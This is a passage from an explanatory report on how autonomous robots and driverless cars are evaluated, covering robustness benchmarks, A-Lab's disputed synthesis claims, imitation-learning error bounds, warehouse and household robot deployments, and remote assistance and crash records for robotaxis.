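| Background | 81.4 percent | 95.8 percent | 93.7 percent |

The success rates in the top row, where nothing changes, are almost useless for predicting those in the other rows. GR00T N1.7 has the highest rate in the top row but succeeds barely half as often as π0.5 when the arm starts in a new pose. A buyer who compares only standard scores could easily choose the robot that needs more help.

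Some of the progress comes from training on more varied recordings. Fei and colleagues retrained one policy on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, and its success rate when the camera was moved rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. With a new starting pose, however, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a more specialised method, which shows a policy the same moment from two camera positions and trains it to make the same movement for both. Success under camera changes rose from 16.8 to 87.2 percent. Training on the same pictures without requiring matching movements gave 79.8 percent, so most of the gain came from the data. These improvements are useful, but a moved camera is no longer an unfamiliar condition for a policy trained with moved cameras.

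Some newer designs also learn to predict how a scene will change. One, described in *ΔWAM* (2026), averaged 87.8 percent success across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points above π0.5. Despite this high average, it succeeded only 60.9 percent of the time with a moved camera and 58.4 percent with a new object layout, compared with 96.2 percent from new starting poses.

In LIBERO-MOR, the success rates of seven policies fell from between 79 and 97 percent to between 40 and 63 percent, averaged over all 22 disturbances. π0.5 had the best result, 62.7 percent. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success rates the most, to a third of their normal level on average. π0.5 kept 67 percent of its normal success rate with mild motion blur, 36 percent with medium blur, and less than 1 percent with strong blur.

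In LIBERO-MOR, the differences between disturbances are probably more reliable than the size of the overall drop in success. π0.5 kept 76.8 percent of its success both with changed brightness and with added shadows. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent whether the blur was mild or strong. A loss that does not grow with the disturbance may come partly from something else that all the altered runs have in common.

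### A-Lab, a laboratory that misread its results

Misperception is harder to notice when the robot also judges its own success. A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products. Its team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

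A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers, which scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles and produce a pattern of peaks. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how machine-learning models suggest which compounds could have produced the peaks. Another program then adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one as closely as possible, a method called Rietveld refinement. A synthesis counts as a success if the target compound makes up more than half of the product by weight.

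Two different crystals can give nearly the same X-ray pattern. In the predicted compounds, each kind of atom had its own fixed position. In many real materials, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew of such disordered versions of most of A-Lab's targets. The ordered version of one magnesium nickel oxide would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that this method could hardly distinguish the two versions of another target, one of five related to the pigment Naples yellow.

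Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes and found problems with 35 of them, in some cases several.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
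| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Their reanalysis had limits too. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and did not present their own fits as definitive. The missing peaks are still strong evidence, because no choice of fitting method would explain their absence.

Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied more data to support the results and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the accuracy of the automatic analysis more important, because analysing the samples was part of what the laboratory was supposed to do alone.

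The team published a formal correction in January 2026, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

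The correction only partly contradicts the critics, because the corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics' most common objection was that such versions were already known. The evidence now supports a narrower claim, that A-Lab ran 353 experiments and usually detected when it had made roughly the intended compound. It does not show that A-Lab could determine whether a compound was new, and people had to establish even the narrower claim.

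A wrong reading can also stop a machine from correcting a failure. A-Lab tries another recipe only if it measures a yield of 50 percent or less, so it stops searching if it wrongly measures a higher yield. A household robot that mistakes a crumpled shirt for a folded one will likewise move on to the next garment without correcting the first.

### Why small errors grow

Most robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. If the recordings show only successful runs, they contain no examples of mistakes, such as a glass slipping out of the gripper. When the arm drifts a centimetre from its usual path, the next camera image differs slightly from the recorded ones, so the next movement is likely to be slightly worse. That movement then produces an image that differs even more.

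In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse a policy trained to imitate a demonstrator can perform than the demonstrator. Suppose a task takes T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 (good) and 1 (useless). If the policy chooses differently from the demonstrator in a share ε of its decisions in situations the demonstrator would reach, its expected total penalty is at most εT² higher than the demonstrator's.

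The proof looks at the first mistake. Until then, the robot has been in exactly the situations that the demonstrator would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at that point. After the mistake, the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 for each of the T − t + 1 decisions from t to the end. Adding up over all the decisions gives:

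extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = εT²

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε_t. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of decisions that the mistake can spoil.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each decision and never recovers from one. It wastes about 5 decisions on average in a task with 100 decisions, and about 19 in a task with 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the waste. If the robot got back on course after each bad decision, it would waste an average of only 0.1 decisions in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. Many real errors are harmless, so growth in proportion to εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of decisions, is the worst case.

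### Learning from corrections

The following year, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The data then include situations caused by the robot's own mistakes and show how to recover from them.

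Under certain assumptions, this reduces the extra cost from order εT² to order εT. If the expert takes over after the robot's first t + 1 decisions instead of its first t, the run can change only if the robot gets the extra decision wrong. If the expert can make up for any single wrong decision at an extra cost of at most u, the later takeover adds at most εu on average. Moving the takeover from the start of the task to the end takes T such steps, so the total extra cost is at most uεT.

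Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches, and the result is useful only if training can make ε small. That requires an expert who gives good answers even in odd situations, and a policy that can learn them all. Above all, mistakes have to be repairable. If the robot drops the glass and it breaks, one bad decision can make every later step fail. In that case u is as large as T, and the limit is again εT².

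Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, tested a practical version of this idea. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations, experts' corrections and the robot's own practice. During some practice runs, an expert watched and took control by teleoperation when the robot went wrong. The team found that these corrections help with large mistakes but do not teach subtle things such as speed. They also found that taking over disrupts the run and that experts are inconsistent. Human correction in practice therefore falls short of the ideal expert in the theory.

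Practice makes up for some of these limits. People label each run as a success or a failure, and a second model learns to predict from camera images how many steps remain until success. If a movement makes the prediction worse, it was probably a mistake. Training marks each movement as good or bad by comparing its effect on the prediction with a set threshold, and always marks the expert's corrections as good. When the policy later runs alone, its instructions include the "good" mark, so it produces the kind of movement that had that mark in training. This lets it learn from failed runs without copying them.

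On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. An espresso counted only if the robot finished every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. With half the failure rate, a robot working a whole shift would complete about twice as many tasks, on average, between failures.

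In longer runs by Amin and colleagues, the policy made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. If nobody helped during those two hours, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 40 minutes on the average time between interventions. The espresso run is more impressive, but it is weaker evidence of recovery if anyone wiped up a spill or freed a jammed part along the way.

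### Noticing a failure and trying again

To recover, a robot has to notice the failure, work out the cause, try something else, and stop or ask for help if that fails too. It can't do the rest if it doesn't notice the failure. The robot in an earlier example had 20 steps to complete, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and could retry a failed step once. The table shows how its result depends on whether it notices failures and whether the second attempt works.

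| Failed steps that the robot notices | Chance that a retry works | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | No retry | 36 percent |
| 80 percent | 95 percent | 79 percent |
| All | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| All | 95 percent | 95 percent |

The third row is realistic for many failures because the original cause is often still there. If someone has knocked the camera, the robot will miss the glass again in the same way, but if the glass slipped because it was wet, a firmer grip might work. Even a rough diagnosis is therefore useful.

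A-Lab recovered from some failures by diagnosing them and trying again. It made 30 of its 36 confirmed compounds with recipes based on the scientific literature. When those recipes failed, it worked out which pairs of ingredients had reacted unhelpfully and chose different ingredients to avoid those reactions. This produced the remaining six compounds and improved the yields of three others. It still failed to make 17 targets.

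In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a general AI model, OpenAI's Astra, directs a Unitree G1 humanoid with a small set of skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. Astra chooses a skill and a target, and the skill reports whether it worked. Some errors, such as the hand missing a drawer handle, lead to an immediate retry within the skill. If the skill still fails, Astra receives the result and can choose a different next step. A policy that simply replays a learned movement gets no such report and may carry on with an empty gripper.

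The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away cartons and fetched medicine from a closed drawer in a kitchen it had explored but never trained in. Policies trained on demonstrations had failed in all 625 attempts with the same type of humanoid in Malaysian homes, although the tasks there were different. HomeBody is an encouraging sign that feedback and planning can make up for some weaknesses in movement, but two tasks in one kitchen are too few to show how often such recovery works. Recovery is also slow, since the video of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed.

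A robot that cannot fix a problem should stop safely or ask for help, but how much help it needs depends on how accurate its alarms are. Suppose the laundry robot fails on 16 of the 160 garments in a shift, notices 80 percent of those failures, and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the garments it folds correctly. It will call a person about 20 times, seven of them for no reason, and still put about three badly folded garments on the stack. Making the alarm more sensitive would catch some of those three but also cause more false calls. It makes sense for the robot to call early when a second attempt could break something, but if it has only dropped a towel, it should try again first.

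Whenever a person answers a robot's call for help, that counts as an intervention, even if the robot does the rest of the work itself. A robot that drops a glass, for example, has recovered only if it picks the glass up itself. A-Lab's team reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets and raised the success rate from 63 to 67 percent. The chemistry was sound, but people had identified the problem and fixed it, so those two successes should be counted separately.

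## Which robots work without people in daily operation?

Some robots already do paid work with very little help, and a robot that calls for help several times a shift can still be worth its price. Companies use the word "deployed" both for robots that have taken over a job and for robots on trial behind a fence, so the word is little help in telling which robots work without people. In a 2026 review, the research group Epoch AI assessed how well the best robot of any shape could do each of 14 specific tasks. It left out robots that follow a fixed script or are remotely controlled by a person, which excludes most of the robots now in factories.

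### Five stages from laboratory to daily use

Epoch AI judged each task on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects. It then placed the task at one of five stages.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants; connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys |
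| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Robots do commercial work of proven economic value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |

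Where a task is placed depends heavily on how Epoch AI defined it. To count as cooking, a robot must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Professional chefs already use a robot called Zippy to cook meat, but people peel and cut the ingredients first, and cooking stays at the first stage. The laundry task is easier because it includes no shirts that need unbuttoning and allows the robot to take ten times as long as a person.

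The stages also describe commercial use, and a robot in commercial use may still depend on people. Epoch AI found no official reliability figures for underwater vehicles and inferred from years of commercial use that they succeed well over 99 percent of the time. The inference is reasonable, since customers would probably stop paying for a machine that kept failing, but it doesn't show how often staff have to rescue one.

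### Why navigation is ahead of manipulation

Robots' ability to navigate is more mature than their ability to handle objects, mainly because navigation tolerates larger errors, according to Epoch AI. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a gripper 10 centimetres from a glass will miss it. Navigation also avoids the contact forces involved in gripping and pushing, and what a robot learns about it in simulation carries over more reliably to the real world.

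Some of the evidence for autonomous navigation is very strong. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, and nobody on Earth could have steered it in flight because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. Mining companies run thousands of self-driving trucks at remote sites with little human oversight. The underwater vehicle Hydrus, which costs $45,000, films pipes and cables down to 300 metres, work that would otherwise need divers or a remotely operated craft.

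Places full of people are harder for robots. Delivery robots carry meals to paying customers in a few cities, but the wheeled ones occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. At Tokyo's Narita Airport, self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors, although they may only be following set routes and avoiding obstacles. Driverless taxis are the best-known example of autonomous navigation.

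### Warehouse arms and the people who feed them

Epoch AI's main example of manipulation in production is Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch that puts items on crowded fabric shelves and takes them off. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it can handle about 75 percent of the items in Amazon's warehouses at roughly the speed of a worker, and that it signals for human help when it cannot move an item. The trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 by June 2025 (Leonida, 2025). Epoch AI notes that the arm operates in a zone without people, although an employee quoted by Amazon describes "working alongside Vulcan".

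In *Stow*, Amazon engineers Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed the stowing robot's latest 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. People checked every outcome.

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot stowed the item correctly | 85.86 percent |
| The robot could not fit the item in but kept hold of it for another try | 9.31 percent |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.77 percent |
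| The robot damaged an item | 0.24 percent |
| Another defect, such as an item sticking out of its compartment | 0.82 percent |

These figures are below the reliability of over 99 percent in Epoch AI's definition of the task. Excluding attempts that the robot can safely repeat, about 5 percent of the remaining attempts still ended in a defect. Stowing is probably harder than the task Epoch AI defines, since the robot has to hold back elastic bands and push other items aside, and Amazon may have improved the robot since. But Epoch AI's reliability estimate for warehouse robots, over 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent, comes from interviews with roboticists, so Amazon's count is better evidence for this robot.

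The robot can be useful without reaching 99 percent. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. One worker checks the incoming items, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds three robots. Together the three stow about 670 items an hour, nearly three times what that worker could stow by hand. But at these rates each robot knocks or drops about ten items an hour onto the floor, which somebody has to pick up. The five outcomes do not cover jams and restarts, so the total human work is higher.

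Simpler picking has been running on a far larger scale for years. Amazon's Robin arms lift packages one at a time from jumbled piles. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that they handle up to 6 million packages a day and have handled more than 2 billion in all. That volume is good evidence that the narrow task works commercially, but it doesn't measure how often people step in.

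The division of work between robot and people is even clearer with Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers onto a conveyor at customers such as Gap, apparently faster than a person. Only the unloading is autonomous, and an employee has to bring the robot to the right place. The estimate of its reliability also comes from the interviews, which put it between 99 and 99.9 percent. That range is wide for a buyer, because it means between one and ten failures per thousand boxes.

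### Napkins, towels and clothes

Epoch AI considers Dyna Robotics, in California, the laundry company with the best evidence of sustained work. In 2025 two of its robot arms spent 24 hours taking cloth napkins from a stack, folding each one four times and putting it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports more than 850 napkins at a success rate of 99.4 percent, or about five failures. The run was an internal test, and Dyna said that nobody intervened, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company added that many policies go wrong only a few hours into a shift, so short tests miss the problem. By the rule of three, 24 hours without an intervention puts the mean time between interventions at eight hours or more.

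Dyna also said that the robots worked at 60 percent of human speed, which is harder to accept. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours works out to about 100 seconds per napkin. If that is 60 percent of human speed, a person would need about a minute to make four folds. The company may have left out pauses and failed grasps when it calculated the speed.

In commercial use, Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months. About 99 percent passed a quality check, so roughly 2,000 failed, or more than 20 a day. This run was longer and more realistic than the napkin run, but Epoch AI doesn't report how many times people intervened. Epoch AI left laundry at "validated in lab" because towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes.

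Results for Dyna's next policy, DYNA-2, show that a robot can complete almost every task and still often fall short of the customer's quality standard. In a press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) reported that DYNA-2 and its predecessor both completed 99.9 percent of tasks, but that DYNA-2's work passed the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Since DYNA-2's work cannot have passed more than 100 percent of the time, the older policy's work must have failed at least 35 percent of the time. At a customer's site where neither policy had trained, 87 percent of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46 percent of the older policy's.

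Two other companies, both using policies from Physical Intelligence, publish the share of work that their robots do alone, a figure that would have been very helpful for 1X's Neo. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold is not presentable. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to Sergey Levine, cofounder of Physical Intelligence. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so at 92 percent a person would be in control for about 38 minutes of every eight hours. According to Weave's account for Physical Intelligence (2026), adding Weave's own recordings to the policy's early training halved interventions per load.

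The other company, Ultra, uses robots to pack real orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If Ultra also measures autonomy by time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could supervise many such robots, as long as they did not all need help at once. These systems are not autonomous in the sense of the original laundry claim, but their makers say how much people are involved clearly enough for a buyer to estimate the cost.

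Loki Robotics has given much less detail. It says its wheeled cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with teleoperation for many unusual situations. They are about ten times slower than a person. Loki doesn't give the number of teleoperated minutes, so people could be controlling the robots for very little of each shift or a great deal of it.

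### Humanoids at work

Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, lifts plastic crates called totes from mobile robots onto conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO, the logistics company that runs the site, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). The count is more credible with a customer's confirmation than it would be from Agility alone. But the commercial agreement dates from June 2024, so if the total was current in October 2026, the whole site averaged about 160 totes per weekday. A person lifting one every 20 seconds would move that many in under an hour. The real pace is higher if GXO hasn't updated the total.

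Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) examines Agility's stock-market filing and investor slides for the missing details. Agility lists three robots at GXO, more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites, and about 98 percent accuracy "while on-task". "On-task" may exclude time the robot spends stopped or waiting for a technician. Agility does not publish totes per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Even the number of robots can be uncertain. The manufacturer Schaeffler says three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight.

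GXO is nevertheless extending Digit to two more sites in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). It also plans to take up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, if trials succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports. The repeat order for Digit suggests that GXO sees promise in it, but GXO's chief executive has said that the company's humanoids have not yet earned a return and are a couple of years away from doing so.

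Figure's best-known record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its Figure 02 robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. The robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a fixture in each cycle, and conventional industrial robots then welded them. Since 90,000 parts make 30,000 sets of three, "contributed to" seems to mean that the robot loaded one set for each car.

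The robot did this work on a real production line, and BMW gives the same totals. But the number of cars adds no information to the number of parts, and neither total measures how well the robot worked alone. Figure set three goals: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no interventions in a shift. It published these goals but not the results. Its totals work out at 150 seconds of running time per cycle, nearly twice the goal. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it could still have met the goal whenever the parts and fixture were ready. The number of interventions would be far more useful, and Figure says it logged every one.

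At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, in a deployment that Figure describes as lasting 11 months. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage.

### Homes the robot has never entered

Physical Intelligence tested its robot policy π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The policy had learned from recordings of about 104 other homes, and Epoch AI reports that it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. It put clothes in baskets and made beds, but often failed on the first try. According to TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of the company's leaders, it succeeded 50 to 80 percent of the time on tasks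 such as cleaning a kitchen. The company wanted 98 to 99 percent before selling to consumers.

The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, including unlocking a door with a key, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 percent and an average progress score of 72 percent on tasks from this set. Most tasks used under nine hours of training data. A model without earlier robot training never succeeded and made 9 percent progress.

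An outsider chose the tasks, so the company could not pick only those its robot did well, though it did leave out two that the gripper could not physically manage. The 52 percent measures how quickly the policy learns a difficult new skill, not how often it would succeed in unfamiliar homes. Epoch AI points out that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

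The most important new household result came in September 2026, when Figure tested its Helix 2.5 policy in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The policy had been trained elsewhere to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and that partial completion earned no credit. The task training had not included the toys, towels or bedding used in the test. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blinded trials, or 56 percent. A version trained without Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour had a 9 percent success rate.

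The true success rate would lie between about 52 and 61 percent if the trials were independent, but the range is probably wider because the 420 trials took place in only 30 homes. The result is still far better than that of the other humanoid, which failed completely in Malaysian homes, although the robots, tasks and training all differed. The result also comes from the robot's maker, which chose the three tasks.

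Figure also released about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the robot recovering from a missed grasp by trying again from another angle. In the same scene, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. This help is fine if the autonomy claim allows it, but a resident who expects to come home to a tidy room would need to know about it. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

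None of these results clearly justifies moving a household task up a stage. Helix 2.5 strengthens the evidence that tidying and towel folding transfer to new homes, but a test in rented homes doesn't count as a deployment, and a robot that fails 44 percent of the time would still leave its owner much of the work. Laundry has the strongest case for moving up to "pilot", because Weave's robots already fold mixed clothing for customers and DYNA-2 did fairly well at an unfamiliar site. Whether it qualifies depends on how much remote help that stage allows. Cooking should stay at its current stage because no robot has come close to doing the full task.

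### Fitting the workplace to the robot

Vulcan's success depends heavily on the equipment around it. A separate machine pulls the elastic bands aside, a turntable-like device rotates each item to face the right way, and the gripper has small conveyor belts built into its fingers. A thin metal plank pushes the other items over, so the new one seldom rubs against them. The robot also chooses from up to 32 waiting items and can match each one to a suitable gap. Amazon split a job that people do with two skilled hands into several easier tasks, and excluded the items the robot could not handle.

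This preparation narrows the autonomy claim but doesn't make it false. A buyer who can reproduce the fence, the prepared items and the worker who supplies them doesn't need evidence that the robot would work in a kitchen. The best test for them is a long run on their own line. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour factory trial. By the rule of three, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.13 percent. Nearly identical trials are the right test for a factory that makes the same seat-belt part all day.

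Such a buyer should also consider ordinary automation. Epoch AI argues that a machine built for one job will outperform a general robot trained only for that job. A general robot makes more sense if the products change every few months or the building has no room for a new production line. The buyer then does need evidence that the robot's skills transfer, at least across those products.

The price per useful hour depends on how many hours the robot can run. Agility has told investors that one robot might bring in about $500,000 over five years, so a customer would pay roughly $100,000 a year. That is about $50 an hour if the robot works one eight-hour shift each weekday, and about $14 if it works 20 hours a day all year. Neither figure includes the wages of anyone who supervises the robot, clears its jams or redoes its work.

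Most households cannot use the same approach, because people don't want to fence off the kitchen or inspect each piece of laundry before the robot handles it, and because furniture, dishes and bedding change without notice. Speed matters less at home, since a robot can spend all afternoon on the laundry while its owner is out. But there may then be nobody to help, so the robot has to recover from its own mistakes.

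## How is the autonomy of driverless cars measured?

Driverless cars, like household robots, have to cope without anyone on hand to help, but they drive on public roads, where officials have collected records of their failures since 2014. Companies report when test drivers take over and when cars crash, and federal investigators examine selected incidents in detail. The companies do not disclose how often people help the cars remotely, which is an important figure.

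### Takeovers by test drivers

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes control from the automated system because of a technical failure or some other concern. Companies with permits to test in California had to report their disengagements and mileage every year. The state's motor vehicle department counted more than 9 million test miles in the 12 months to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

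Miles per disengagement is the driverless-car equivalent of a robot's mean time between interventions, and it depends just as much on what the company counts as a disengagement. The company also chooses which roads to test on. A team that tests on wide suburban streets at midday will report fewer disengagements than one that sends its cars into a crowded city centre to find their weaknesses, even if the second team has the better car. Because the reports cover only testing, they leave out driverless taxi services that already carry paying passengers.

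Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes a planned robotaxi service by Uber and Nuro, still cited the figures, pointing out that Nuro drove fewer test miles in 2025 than in 2024 and had a higher disengagement rate. The higher rate could mean that the software got worse or that Nuro moved to harder streets, and the rate alone can't show which. In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins called the reports a reminder of how little there was to measure success by.

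On 28 April 2026, California made what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called the most significant update to its rules since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The draft replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of particular incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Under instructions from the California DMV (2026), companies now have to report "vehicle immobilizations" and system failures that affect driving, with monthly filings from 26 August. Companies still have some room to decide what counts as a system failure, but less room to decide what counts as an immobilization, because other drivers can see a car stuck in the road.

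### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The companies disclosed more about what the staff are allowed to do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer should still be able to get to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

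Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, and Tesla give their remote staff quite different powers.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for help | The car | The car or a rider |
| Ordinary help | Answers to questions and suggested paths, which the car can reject | Advice, changes to the path or destination, and short nudges forwards or backwards |
| Direct control | None in service. A tool can prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo had used it only in training | A last resort. An operator can take over at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph |
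| Where the staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |

Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, and a car is not autonomous while a person is driving it remotely. Waymo's staff give remote assistance, which is compatible with Level 4, the grade for cars that can reach a safe stop without human help. But even staff who only answer questions can decide what the car does next.

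Delay matters less for advice than for steering. In its letter, Waymo put the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and said a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds". Markey's office cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. A car that brakes for itself does not need an answer that quickly. The scene may change before the answer arrives, but the companies say their cars check for this before acting on advice.

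Waymo called the rate at which its cars ask human agents for help a trade secret. It also said the raw number would mean little, because the car resolves the vast majority of these requests itself before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so the figures could mislead. Both objections to the raw figures have some merit, but they are reasons to publish more figures rather than none, such as the number of answers that changed the car's plan and the minutes of human attention used.

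Waymo's staffing figures limit how much remote help its cars can be getting. About 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time, for more than 3,000 cars and 400,000 paid trips a week. Together they work about 706,000 minutes a week, or about 106 seconds per trip even if they are never idle. That is too little time for someone to be steering each car remotely, but enough to give ten ten-second answers on every trip.

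### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the only large operator whose rate of remote help became public. In November 2023, *The New York Times* reported that its staff assisted the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. These figures can both be true, because the first measures how often staff helped and the second measures the share of driving time they spent helping. For example, a car that averages 12 miles per hour and gets help every four miles is helped three times an hour. If each session lasts 36 seconds, the car still drives without help 97 percent of the time.

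On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet under it. Pulling over is usually the right response to a crash, but here it did harm because the software had not identified what the car had hit.

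Cruise's first written report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise initially showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

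Federal crash data start with companies' own reports. If a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, a researcher counting crashes by severity may misclassify it. Officials uncovered the omission because they could demand the full recording, which is the main advantage of an investigation over a reporting scheme.

### Waymo's crashes against a human benchmark

Waymo publishes the most extensive safety record of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

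| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

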